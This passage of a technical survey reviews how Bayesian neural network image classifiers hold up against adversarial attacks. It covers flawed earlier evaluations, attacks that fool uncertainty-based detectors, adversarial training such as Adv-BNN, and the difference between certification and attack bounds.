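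|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.57% | 32.8% | 6.7% | – | – |
| Dropout | 10.2% | 0.52% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field VI | 2.6% | 0.64% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| FSVI | 41.9% | 0.60% | 23.9% | 5.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary | 37.2% | 1.10% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

After PGD, every BNN's accuracy was below the 10% expected from random guessing, and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the ordinary network did slightly better than all of them. These gaps are too small to matter. Feng and colleagues say they hadn't tuned the attacks to reduce accuracy to zero, though they believe this is possible.

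The FGSM columns show how a weak attack could have led to the opposite conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the FSVI network kept 43.9% accuracy under FGSM and the ordinary network kept 24.0%, but PGD reduced FSVI's advantage to half a percentage point. On MNIST, FSVI did far better than mean-field VI under FGSM, but the two were equally vulnerable to PGD.

If the posterior had hidden the gradients in these networks, PGD couldn't have found an adversarial example for nearly every image.

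### Results at smaller perturbation sizes

When every network's accuracy is close to zero, we can't tell whether one is slightly better than another. An image that a BNN gets wrong at $\varepsilon=0.3$ might need a change of only 0.05, or one of 0.29. Researchers chose the standard sizes partly because they defeat ordinary networks completely, so a moderately more robust BNN could still score zero there. Judging Carbone and colleagues fairly therefore requires results nearer to the size they used.

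On Fashion-MNIST, both groups used attacks of the same size, 0.1. Under PGD, the HMC network of Carbone and colleagues kept 82.6% accuracy, while that of Feng and colleagues kept 6.7%. For VI, the figures are 91.6% and 5.5%. The networks had different designs, but it's hard to believe that this accounts for a gap of more than 75 percentage points when an ordinary network with Feng and colleagues' design kept only 8.0%.

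Feng and colleagues mention another case, in the code for a 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues on certified robustness. The attack in that code followed the expected gradient and applied softmax twice. According to Feng and colleagues, these errors produce a robust accuracy of 40% for HMC at 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, where a correct attack would leave about 6%. That effect is larger than expected from the arithmetic above. The networks may also have had saturated logits, or the disagreement between samples may have mattered more than it does with two classes.

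The results on MNIST are less clear. Feng and colleagues also attacked their own networks over a range of smaller $\varepsilon$, and varied the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Robust accuracy at small $\varepsilon$ depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed. They plotted the highest and lowest values for each method and found no marked advantage for BNNs. Most of the settings they varied belong to VI, dropout and ordinary training, so the comparison is probably weaker evidence about HMC.

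This variation weakens both sides of the argument. If two ordinary networks trained with different learning rates can differ a lot at $\varepsilon=0.1$, comparing one BNN with one ordinary network can't show that Bayesian averaging caused the difference.

### The revised experiments of the original researchers

In a revised version of their paper, Bortolussi and colleagues replaced the 2020 table with new experiments. They attacked networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, used 50 posterior samples for each gradient and added a Carlini-Wagner attack. They kept $\varepsilon=0.1$ for MNIST but reduced it to 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST.

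| Dataset and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

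These figures are much lower than those of 2020. For VI on MNIST, robust accuracy after PGD was 93.8% in the first paper and 50.8% in the revised one, at the same $\varepsilon$. On Fashion-MNIST, the revised attacks used half the perturbation size, yet PGD reduced robust accuracy to 58.1% for VI, compared with 91.6% in the first paper, and to 63.9% for HMC, compared with 82.6%. The networks were different, but the most likely explanation is that the 2020 attacks were very weak.

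The gap between HMC and ordinary training on MNIST is still large, at 86.4% versus 33.4%, but there are three reasons to doubt that the real difference is that big.

The paper still defines its attacks by the expected gradient. It drops the comparison with random noise, which was the clearest warning in the first version, so readers can't tell whether the new attacks work better than random noise.

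The HMC network was also seven points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images. Blaas and Roberts (2021) found that a BNN's prior can make it more robust but less accurate. A prior that keeps the weights small limits how fast the output can change with the input, but also how well the network can fit the data. An ordinary network with small weights might show the same pattern, so a fair comparison would need networks with equal clean accuracy.

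At the same $\varepsilon$, the genetic attack of Yuan and colleagues left as few as 55% to 57% of the images correctly classified by an HMC network that was probably similar to this one.

An HMC-trained network may still have a moderate advantage on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Nobody has shown that this advantage would hold against a correct PGD attack with many steps, and the results on Fashion-MNIST give little reason to expect that it would.

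The body of the revised journal paper by Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2024) doesn't discuss the criticisms by Feng and colleagues, perhaps only because the two papers first appeared in the same year. The revised paper's abstract still claims that BNNs can combine high accuracy with robustness to both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Both papers were peer-reviewed, so a reader who finds only one of them will think the question is more settled than it is.

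### How to test a Bayesian network

Besides attacking the loss of the average prediction, watching for gradients that shrink to zero and turning to AutoAttack if PGD fails, Feng and colleagues have four recommendations for anyone who evaluates a BNN:

- Check whether the BNN already outputs probabilities, and if so remove the softmax function from the attack's loss.
- Freeze the normalisation layers at test time, but keep every random part of the network switched on, including dropout.

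- Increase $\varepsilon$ until the network breaks, and look for masked gradients if it breaks only at a larger size. If it never breaks, attack an ordinary network built from the posterior's parameters, or a few fixed samples.

- Design the attack for the whole system. If the user rejects uncertain predictions, the attacker should target the uncertainty too.

The advice to attack one ordinary network amounts to recommending the MEAN attack or something close to it, although Feng and colleagues don't name MEAN.

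The list could also include the random-noise test that Carbone and colleagues ran in 2020, which needs no gradients and takes only one prediction per image. It would have exposed this problem immediately if they had read the result as a warning. Trying several values of $\varepsilon$ is just as important, because much of the later confusion comes from comparing results at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with results at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

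### What the re-examination leaves open

Experiments on small networks with approximate sampling cannot refute the theorem about vanishing expected gradients, because the theorem concerns infinitely wide networks with an exact posterior.

The HMC results of Feng and colleagues have limits. They put the size of the network at about 100,000 weights and leave the robustness of larger HMC-trained BNNs as an open question. The appendix describes a run on only 10,000 training images, with 100 samples discarded at the start and 100 kept. Each sample took 20 steps of size 0.001. With the usual settings for the random push, a typical weight would move by only about 0.02 between one sample and the next, so the samples may all lie close together. (The appendix gives this run an accuracy of about 96%, while the HMC network in the main results reached 99.3%, so the main results may come from a different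 run.)

Izmailov and colleagues took tens of thousands of steps for each HMC sample. The HMC runs in this debate took far fewer, so they approximate the exact posterior much more roughly. In the original experiments, Carbone and colleagues took 10 steps of size 0.005 for each sample. If closely spaced samples prevent the gradients from cancelling, the vulnerable networks of Feng and colleagues don't show what a well-sampled posterior would do. But then the networks of Carbone and colleagues should have been vulnerable too, so faulty attacks remain the best explanation for their apparent robustness.

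Feng and colleagues didn't rerun Yuan and colleagues' experiments, but their findings give more reason to doubt the PGD baseline in those experiments, which closely resembles the faulty attack of 2020. Both attacks used the expected gradient against small HMC networks on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and both failed on about 95% or more of the images.

PGD succeeded against the SWAG networks, so the attack code can't have been completely broken. A fault that depends on the network, such as saturated logits, fits this better than a second softmax, which would have affected every kind of posterior. This doesn't prove that the baseline was faulty, because the gradients may really have cancelled. To find out which happened, one could divide the logits by 100, attack the loss of the average prediction for 40 steps, and check whether the genetic attack still does better.

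More recent tests haven't settled the question for larger networks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* attacks a convolutional BNN on MNIST with 50 steps of PGD and with PGD+, an attack that Feng and colleagues designed to target both accuracy and uncertainty. It limits the Euclidean length of the alteration instead of the change in each pixel, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Arce and colleagues also use MNIST to attack an image classifier. Both papers rely on VI, so the ResNet-18s of Feng and colleagues are better evidence about larger BNNs, and neither paper tests HMC at that size.

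## Can an attacker also fool the network's uncertainty?

A BNN that misclassifies an altered image could still be useful if its uncertainty were high, because the user would then have reason not to trust the answer. The proposed defence, selective prediction, discards every prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The user loses some correct answers, because some ordinary images are also hard to classify, but an attacker now has to change the predicted class while keeping the uncertainty below the threshold.

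### Total, data and model uncertainty

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For class probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. The total uncertainty of a BNN is the entropy of its average prediction, and it has two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y\mid x,w))\big]+I(y;w)$$

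One part of the network's uncertainty is data uncertainty, the average entropy of the sampled networks' individual predictions. The other is model uncertainty, the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much we would learn about the weights from the true label. Model uncertainty is zero when all the sampled networks make the same prediction.

In the first section's example, three networks classified a picture of a 7. They assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to "7", and the rest to "1". The total uncertainty is 0.61, of which 0.50 is data uncertainty and 0.11 is model uncertainty.

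In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) argued that a detector should use model uncertainty rather than total uncertainty. If a badly written digit could be a 1 or a 7, every network may give each class a probability of one half. Total uncertainty is then 0.69, the maximum for two classes, so a detector that thresholds it would reject a harmless image. But model uncertainty is zero because the networks agree. If adversarial images lie off the data manifold, the networks should disagree about them, which would raise both total and model uncertainty.

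Other researchers had used the variance of the sampled probabilities. Smith and Gal showed that this variance is roughly proportional to model uncertainty. In the example, the variances for the two classes add up to 0.09, close to the exact value of 0.11. Rawat and colleagues also used the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks that don't choose the most popular class. In the example, it is one third. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, contrasts the entropy formula with measures of how far pairs of predictions diverge.

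The choice of measure matters less if the attacker can make all the networks confident in the same wrong class, because these measures are then all close to zero. Smith and Gal pointed out that model uncertainty cannot exceed total uncertainty, and that an attack that makes a wrong class very probable lowers the entropy as a side effect. The attacker still has to get the uncertainty below the user's threshold, which may be very low if clean images have almost no model uncertainty.

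### Early evidence for the defence

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed using Monte Carlo dropout to detect adversarial examples. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner tested this method and nine others. Feng and colleagues say that Carlini and Wagner broke it, while Smith and Gal call it a "partial exception" to the general failure of the detection methods. Both descriptions could be right if the detector made the attack harder without stopping it.

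Rawat and colleagues attacked four kinds of BNN on MNIST with FGSM. Accuracy fell quickly as $\varepsilon$ grew, but all three of their uncertainty measures were much higher for the altered images than for clean ones. Random noise had a similar effect. Their objective, the loss of the average prediction, was sound, but they took only one gradient step. An attack that barely crosses the boundary between two classes leaves the image where the BNN is most uncertain.

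Smith and Gal moved from digits to photographs of cats and dogs, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. They reported that model uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout could help detect the adversarial photographs. Bekasov and Murray (2018) studied detection with sampling methods and VI, but only on simplified synthetic data.

According to Feng and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues carried out the first successful attack on a Bayesian detector of adversarial examples in 2018. They attacked both the predictions and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier rather than a BNN, so their result didn't settle the question for BNNs. In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the uncertainty of ordinary networks and Monte Carlo dropout without changing the predicted classes. They raised uncertainty for correct predictions and lowered it for wrong ones, which requires knowing the true labels.

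Tramèr proved in 2022 that a good detector of adversarial examples can be turned into a robust classifier, although the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation. A claim to have solved detection is therefore nearly as strong as a claim to have solved robust classification, which is a reason to be cautious about such claims.

### The two stages of PGD+

Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to produce wrong predictions with low uncertainty:

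1. For 40 steps, PGD moves the image away from the class that the BNN originally predicted.
2. For another 40 steps, starting from the result, PGD lowers the total uncertainty. The image must stay within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

Each step uses 10 sampled networks, and neither stage needs the true label.

The order of the two stages matters because entropy doesn't depend on which class is more likely. Suppose a BNN gives a picture of a 7 a probability of 0.98 for "7" and 0.02 for "1", so its entropy is 0.10. If the first stage lowers the probability of "7" to 0.40, the BNN is wrong, but the entropy has risen to 0.67 and a threshold on entropy would probably catch the attack. The second stage then lowers the entropy by pushing the probability of "7" down further. At 0.02, the entropy is back to 0.10, the same as for the clean picture. If the first stage had stopped at 0.55, the second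 would probably have pushed the probability of "7" back up and undone the attack.

Feng and colleagues found PGD+ stronger than both an 80-step attack on the prediction alone and an attack on a weighted sum of the prediction and uncertainty objectives. They attacked only total uncertainty because they found no advantage in using model uncertainty for detection.

### What the scores mean

Feng and colleagues tested a detector by mixing equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, discarding the most uncertain ones and measuring accuracy on the rest. They repeated this for every rejection rate from 0% to 99%. The average selective accuracy is the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate.

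They give 87.5% as the score of a perfect detector, 50% for a random one and 12.5% for the worst possible, assuming that the BNN gets every clean image right and every adversarial one wrong. The 50% is correct, but the other two figures treat the curves as straight lines. If a perfect detector discards 25 of 100 images, all of them adversarial, then 50 of the remaining 75 are correct, which is 67% and not 75%. In general, its accuracy at rejection rate $r$ is $0.5/(1-r)$ up to $r=0.5$ and 1 after that. The correct limits are therefore

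$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\ln 2\approx 84.7\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12-\tfrac12\ln 2\approx 15.3\%$$

The corrected limits fit the published results much better. Several of the worst scores are between 15.2% and 15.3%, so those detectors failed as completely as possible. The lower limit drops slightly if the BNN misclassifies some clean images. Scores above 84.7% are possible when an attack leaves many images correctly classified, as FGSM does.

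### Results by inference method

The following table gives the average selective accuracy for detecting adversarial examples. The networks are the same as in the classification tests of the previous section.

| Training | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% | – | – |
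| Dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Mean-field VI | 35.3% | 20.3% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| FSVI | 38.8% | 17.5% | 30.9% | 24.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Every method except HMC did far worse than random rejection, even under ordinary PGD, which doesn't target the uncertainty. PGD keeps going after it crosses the decision boundary, so the wrong class becomes more and more probable and the entropy falls. PGD+ made a large difference for mean-field VI and FSVI on MNIST but little or none on CIFAR-10, where PGD had already brought the scores close to the minimum.

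FGSM was much less effective. Scores under this attack ranged from 62% to 89%, better than random rejection in every case. This agrees with the observation by Rawat and colleagues, which was probably correct but was about a weak attack.

HMC on MNIST is an exception that Feng and colleagues don't mention when they write that all the methods failed. Its score of 60.2% under PGD+ is about 30% of the way from a random detector to a perfect one. The HMC network was also less confident in its mistakes. Negative log-likelihood is large when a BNN is confidently wrong. Under PGD+, its average over the images the user keeps was 4.5 for HMC and between 10 and 11 for the other three methods.

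This may be a real benefit of a better posterior, since the attacker has to make a more varied set of networks agree on the same wrong class. But Feng and colleagues used only 10 sampled networks per step against all four methods, so the result is worth retesting with a stronger attack. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC did worse than random rejection.

A very low score means the uncertainty still separates clean from adversarial images, but the adversarial images tend to have the lower uncertainty. A user could in principle reject images for which the network is unusually certain. An attacker who knew this could stop the second stage of PGD+ as soon as the entropy reached a typical value for clean images.

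All these results are for the standard perturbation sizes. Feng and colleagues leave the effect of smaller perturbations on detection to future research, so uncertainty might still give a useful warning against a weaker attacker.

### The cats and dogs again

Feng and colleagues also corrected Smith and Gal's experiment, which used a ResNet-50 and is the largest test of a Bayesian detector discussed so far. The clipping error described in the previous section had made the noisy photographs nearly identical, and the BNN's uncertainty on them was so low that the detector accepted them as harmless.

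After the repairs, Feng and colleagues repeated the original ten-step attack with $\varepsilon=10/255$. With a useful detector, accuracy on the remaining photographs should rise as the user discards more of them, but it stayed flat or fell. Model uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. PGD with 40 steps fooled the detector more thoroughly, and the gradients shrank during the attack, which suggests that the attack could be made even stronger.

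They therefore built TransferPGD+, which first switches off dropout and attacks the resulting ordinary network, much as the MEAN attack does with the posterior means. It then switches dropout back on and takes 40 steps to lower the BNN's uncertainty, with 10 samples per step. TransferPGD+ cut the accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector. The first stage gives the attacker a starting point that doesn't depend on the BNN's shrinking gradients, and the second corrects for the difference between the ordinary network and the BNN.

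### Images of an unfamiliar kind

People also use a BNN's uncertainty to detect inputs that don't belong to any of its classes. A network trained on digits has no correct answer for a picture of a shoe, so the user wants it to be uncertain. An attacker has an easier task here, because every answer is already wrong and the attacker only has to lower the uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and attacked only the unfamiliar ones, using PGD to lower the network's total uncertainty about them. The unfamiliar images came from Fashion-MNIST for MNIST networks, MNIST for Fashion-MNIST networks, and photographs of house numbers for CIFAR-10 networks. The table again gives average selective accuracy.

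| Training | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9% | 47.2% | 77.6% | 45.1% | – | – |
| Dropout | 83.9% | 20.0% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| Mean-field VI | 83.9% | 18.0% | 75.3% | 16.8% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| FSVI | 84.1% | 15.5% | 76.8% | 15.2% | 80.5% | 15.2% |

Without an attack, the detectors worked very well and were almost perfect on MNIST. After PGD, the three methods that need less compute rejected nearly all the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones. FSVI, which Feng and colleagues had chosen for its good uncertainty estimates, had the lowest or joint lowest score on every dataset.

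HMC did much better, but its scores were still below 50%, so Feng and colleagues describe it as worse than random rejection. But the difference is small. The HMC network misclassified about 8% of clean Fashion-MNIST images, so random rejection would score about 46% on that dataset, compared with 45.1% for HMC. It is therefore safer to say that the attack made HMC's uncertainty useless than that the attack reversed it.

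Feng and colleagues found FGSM too weak to reverse these detectors, and it had little effect on CIFAR-10. But its single step was sometimes enough, reducing FSVI's score on Fashion-MNIST to 28.9%.

### Raising uncertainty instead of lowering it

An attacker may also want a BNN to be uncertain about images it would classify correctly. The user then discards good predictions, or has to check so many by hand that the system is no longer worth using.

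Arce and colleagues attacked in both directions. They trained a small BNN on MNIST by VI, with two hidden layers of ten units, and used pictures of the letters A to J as unfamiliar inputs. The attacker chooses a target distribution $\pi$ over the classes and looks for the altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid x',D)\big)$$

To raise the network's uncertainty about a digit, the attacker chooses a $\pi$ that gives every class the same probability. To lower its uncertainty about a letter, the attacker chooses a $\pi$ that gives one class a probability of 1.

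Raising the uncertainty was easier than lowering it, perhaps because an image only has to approach the boundaries between classes to raise it, while lowering it requires the sampled networks to agree. An alteration with a Euclidean length of 0.5 made the BNN so uncertain about the digits that it was nearly useless for telling them from letters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average change is about 0.02 per pixel, far smaller than the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues allowed. Using alterations of the same length to lower the uncertainty about the letters also nearly removed the difference between the two groups.

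The gradient of this objective contains a ratio of two averages over the posterior, and estimating both from the same few samples gives a biased answer. Arce and colleagues remove the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo:

- The attacker picks a sample size at random from a doubling sequence.
- The attacker estimates the ratio from all the samples, then subtracts the mean of the estimates from the two halves. (At the smallest size there is nothing to subtract.)
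- Dividing the result by the probability of having picked that size gives an estimate that is correct on average.

The bias may not matter much in practice, since Feng and colleagues succeeded with 10 samples per step and no correction.

The same method works for numerical predictions. In the wine example, the dishonest winery tried to double a bottle's predicted quality and quadruple the variance. An alteration of length 0.7 raised the BNN's probability that the quality exceeded 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. The variance also rose, so a buyer who checked it might have become suspicious.

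*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* also uses an attack called PGD+, but in its MNIST tests the second stage raises the entropy. Its undefended BNN was 96% accurate on clean images, 6% after PGD and 53% after this version of PGD+. Raising the entropy pulls images back towards the decision boundary, and some cross back into the correct class. The 53% is therefore not evidence that a BNN can withstand the original PGD+.

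### Detectors with extra machinery

A defender can train a separate detector on the outputs of the BNN's hidden layers instead of relying on the entropy of its final output. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) run each image through the BNN several times and record the outputs of selected hidden layers. They measure how far the distribution of these outputs is from the distribution for training images of the predicted class. A logistic regression classifier then uses these distances to decide whether the image is adversarial.

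Against PGD on CIFAR-10, this detector caught 81.3% of adversarial examples at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Random weights seemed to help. The probability that the detector ranked an adversarial image above a clean one was between 0.92 and 0.99 for each class with a BNN, compared with between 0.41 and 0.73 with an ordinary network of the same design.

In these tests the attacker knew the BNN but not the detector. Li and colleagues then designed an attack against both. They had noticed that PGD increased the spread of values in the hidden layers, so they added a penalty to PGD that keeps the scores of the different classes close together.

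| Dataset | Caught at 1% false alarms, PGD | Caught at 1% false alarms, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73.3% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet subset | 72.9% | 22.1% |

Li and colleagues call the result on CIFAR-10 "not bad", because the overall ranking score fell only from 0.971 to 0.893. That score averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones that no user would accept. The detector caught only 0.2% of adversarial images at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 60.6% at a 10% rate.

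A stronger attack may well exist. Li and colleagues considered the detector's gradients hard to obtain, so they used the penalty as an indirect way to fool it. But keeping the class scores close together should raise the entropy, so a user who also checked total uncertainty might catch some of these images.

Setting up the detector also requires knowing what kind of attack to expect. On CIFAR-10, the effects of PGD were clearest in the later layers and those of the Carlini-Wagner attack in some earlier ones, so Li and colleagues selected the layers using examples of adversarial images. The effects of a new attack could be clearest in other layers.

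### Recent claims that uncertainty gives a warning

Some recent papers still recommend Monte Carlo dropout as a warning system. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that the uncertainty about one image rose from 0.222 to 0.555 under an attack with $\varepsilon=0.05$. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that model uncertainty rose sharply under attacks on a face classifier, and calls this a reliable signal. Both papers used standard attacks such as FGSM and PGD, which try only to change the prediction. An attacker who knew the uncertainty was being watched would try to lower it too.

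Even standard attacks don't always raise uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) measured the entropy of predictions from CLIP, a large model that matches images with text descriptions, on 16 datasets. The attacks lowered the entropy on most of them, so the model was wrong and more confident than before. CLIP isn't Bayesian, but Feng and colleagues saw the same effect with ordinary PGD on BNNs.

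Whether uncertainty rises or falls probably depends on how far an attack pushes the image beyond the boundary, which the attacker controls. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) therefore includes attacks in training so that the uncertainty stays reliable under them. It uses a single network that estimates its uncertainty in one pass, instead of averaging over sampled weights.

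## Can a Bayesian network be trained or proved to resist attack?

A defender can train a BNN on adversarial examples, as with ordinary networks. According to Feng and colleagues, adversarial training is the only kind of defence whose results on ordinary networks have held up at the standard perturbation sizes. Däubener and colleagues used the MEAN attack to make such training faster, and other researchers have built the search for adversarial examples into variational inference. Because failed attacks cannot show that no adversarial example exists near a given image, a defender can also try to prove it.

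### Adv-BNN

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, changed one term of the ELBO, the objective that variational inference maximises. In their version, $q$ is a mean-field Gaussian and the objective is

$$\max_q\;\sum_i\;\min_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid\tilde x_i,w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The only new part is the minimum. For each training image, PGD searches for the alteration that makes the correct label least likely, drawing a new network at every step. The algorithm then keeps the altered images fixed and updates the mean and standard deviation of each weight. In practice, Liu and colleagues multiply the KL term by a factor between 0 and 1, because the full penalty can be too strong for a large network or a small dataset.

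Because the expectation is outside the logarithm, PGD here maximises the average loss, which is the weaker target. This objective follows from the ELBO, but the resulting training images aren't necessarily the worst ones for the average prediction.

Liu and colleagues argue that adversarial training, to a first approximation, penalises large gradients on the training images, but that on complex datasets the gradients on test images stay large. They hoped that combining it with random weights would help. They compared Adv-BNN with an adversarially trained ordinary network on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (photographs 96 pixels square, with only 5,000 for training) and a subset of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

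| Dataset | ε | Ordinary network | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 | 0 | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| STL-10 | 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| STL-10 | 0.07 | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet subset | 0 | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.02 | 7.5% | 24.6% |

They also tested a BNN without adversarial training and found that it was no more robust than an ordinary network. Adversarial examples made on one network transferred easily to the other, doing about 85% as much damage as examples made directly on the target. People mostly cite the paper for its defence, but it also gave evidence against the robustness of BNNs as early as 2018.

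### What averaged gradients did to the gains

The attack in these tests used one sampled network per step. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) repeated the STL-10 experiment with the published models but averaged the gradients of several sampled networks at each step. He left out the other two datasets because of problems in the released code. He also adjusted the ordinary network's training settings and trained a new Adv-BNN on images from the averaged attack.

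| STL-10 | Clean | ε = 0.035, one network per step | ε = 0.035, averaged | ε = 0.07, one network per step | ε = 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged attack in training | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Under the averaged attack, the original Adv-BNN was no more robust than the retuned ordinary network at $\varepsilon=0.035$ and slightly less robust at 0.07. The new Adv-BNN beat the retuned network by 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points respectively, but Zimmermann thinks these gaps may only reflect the choice of training settings.

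The comparison is slightly unfair to Adv-BNN, whose clean accuracy was six points higher than the retuned network's. The ordinary network of Liu and colleagues had even higher clean accuracy but was less robust, so the two ordinary networks show a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Linear interpolation between them suggests that an ordinary network with Adv-BNN's clean accuracy of 59.9% would keep about 28.5% accuracy at an attack size of 0.035 and 8.4% at 0.07. Adv-BNN kept 30.3% and 8.6%, so it has at most a small advantage at the smaller size. Even that may be an overestimate, because Zimmermann's attack still followed the expected gradient instead of the gradient of the loss of the average prediction.

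Liu and colleagues checked their attack by increasing the number of steps from 20 to 1,000, which hardly changed the accuracy. But an attack with noisy gradient signs can level off well short of its best result. For example, one sampled network might give the right sign for a pixel 54% of the time. If each step has length $\varepsilon/10$ and the gradient stays constant, the pixel wanders between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, and its average displacement settles at about $0.5\varepsilon$ in the right direction, however long the attack runs. Averaging ten networks per step raises this to about $0.85\varepsilon$. Testing with more steps can therefore miss a weakness that averaging more networks per step would reveal.

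Few later papers have tried to train BNNs directly on adversarial images. Feng and colleagues report that Uchendu and colleagues did so in 2021 and saw small improvements.

### Collapse to a single mode

According to Feng and colleagues, Doan and colleagues (2022) argue that direct adversarial training can make the posterior collapse to a single mode, or peak. The sampled networks then resemble one another, so averaging them gains very little. Doan and colleagues add an objective based on information gain, which usually means how much some data would reveal about the weights.

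The warning is plausible, but it applies less obviously to Adv-BNN, since a mean-field Gaussian has only one peak to begin with. It matters more for methods that could otherwise keep several peaks. Zimmermann's result also suggests a simple way to test any such defence, by checking whether its advantage remains when the attacker averages many samples.

### Is the result still a posterior?

Feng and colleagues object that Adv-BNN and the method of Doan and colleagues are not standard Bayesian inference. Raising the ELBO is guaranteed to bring $q$ closer to the posterior only if the training data, and therefore $\log p(D)$, stay fixed. These methods keep replacing the training images with adversarial ones, so the final $q$ does not approximate the posterior of the original model.

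This objection is correct, but someone who wants only a robust classifier can ignore it. They need good accuracy on clean images and under the strongest available attacks, and neither depends on where the weight distribution came from. The objection matters to someone who wants to interpret the spread of the networks as uncertainty given the real data, or to rely on the theorem about vanishing gradients, which assumes the exact posterior.

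There is also a middle position. Generalised Bayesian inference allows any loss in place of the negative log-likelihood, so a defender can define

$$q(w)\;\propto\;p(w)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_i\max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(\tilde x_i,w),y_i)\Big)$$

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses a well-defined distribution that favours weights with a low worst-case loss, which it calls a robust posterior. It derives guarantees for how well this posterior performs on new data, with and without an attacker. So far this work covers linear and generalised linear models, which are much simpler than neural networks.

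Adv-BNN doesn't fit the formula directly, because it uses a single altered image optimized against all the networks together, while the formula uses a separate worst-case image for each network. In this respect Adv-BNN is closer to a real attack, since an attacker can submit only one image at a time.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for each image it covers, that no alteration within $\varepsilon$ changes the answer, while an attack gives an upper bound. If an attack leaves 80% of the images correctly classified and a certificate covers 75%, robust accuracy is between 75% and 80%. If the certificate covers none, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

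For BNNs, researchers certify two different properties. Let $T$ be the set of all permitted alterations of an image and $S$ the set of acceptable outputs. Probabilistic safety is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives an acceptable output for every image in $T$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)=\mathrm{Prob}_{w}\big(\forall x\in T,\; f(x,w)\in S\big)$$

The other property is that the average prediction favours the correct class for every image in $T$. A BNN can have either property without the other. In the earlier two-network example, an attacker who can move the picture up to 0.7 in either direction can fool network A at one end and network B at the other. Neither network is safe over the whole range, so $P_{\text{safe}}=0$, but the average prediction stays correct for shifts of up to 0.78. If three networks instead give the true class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01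 throughout $T$, two are safe but the average is 0.34, so the BNN is wrong.

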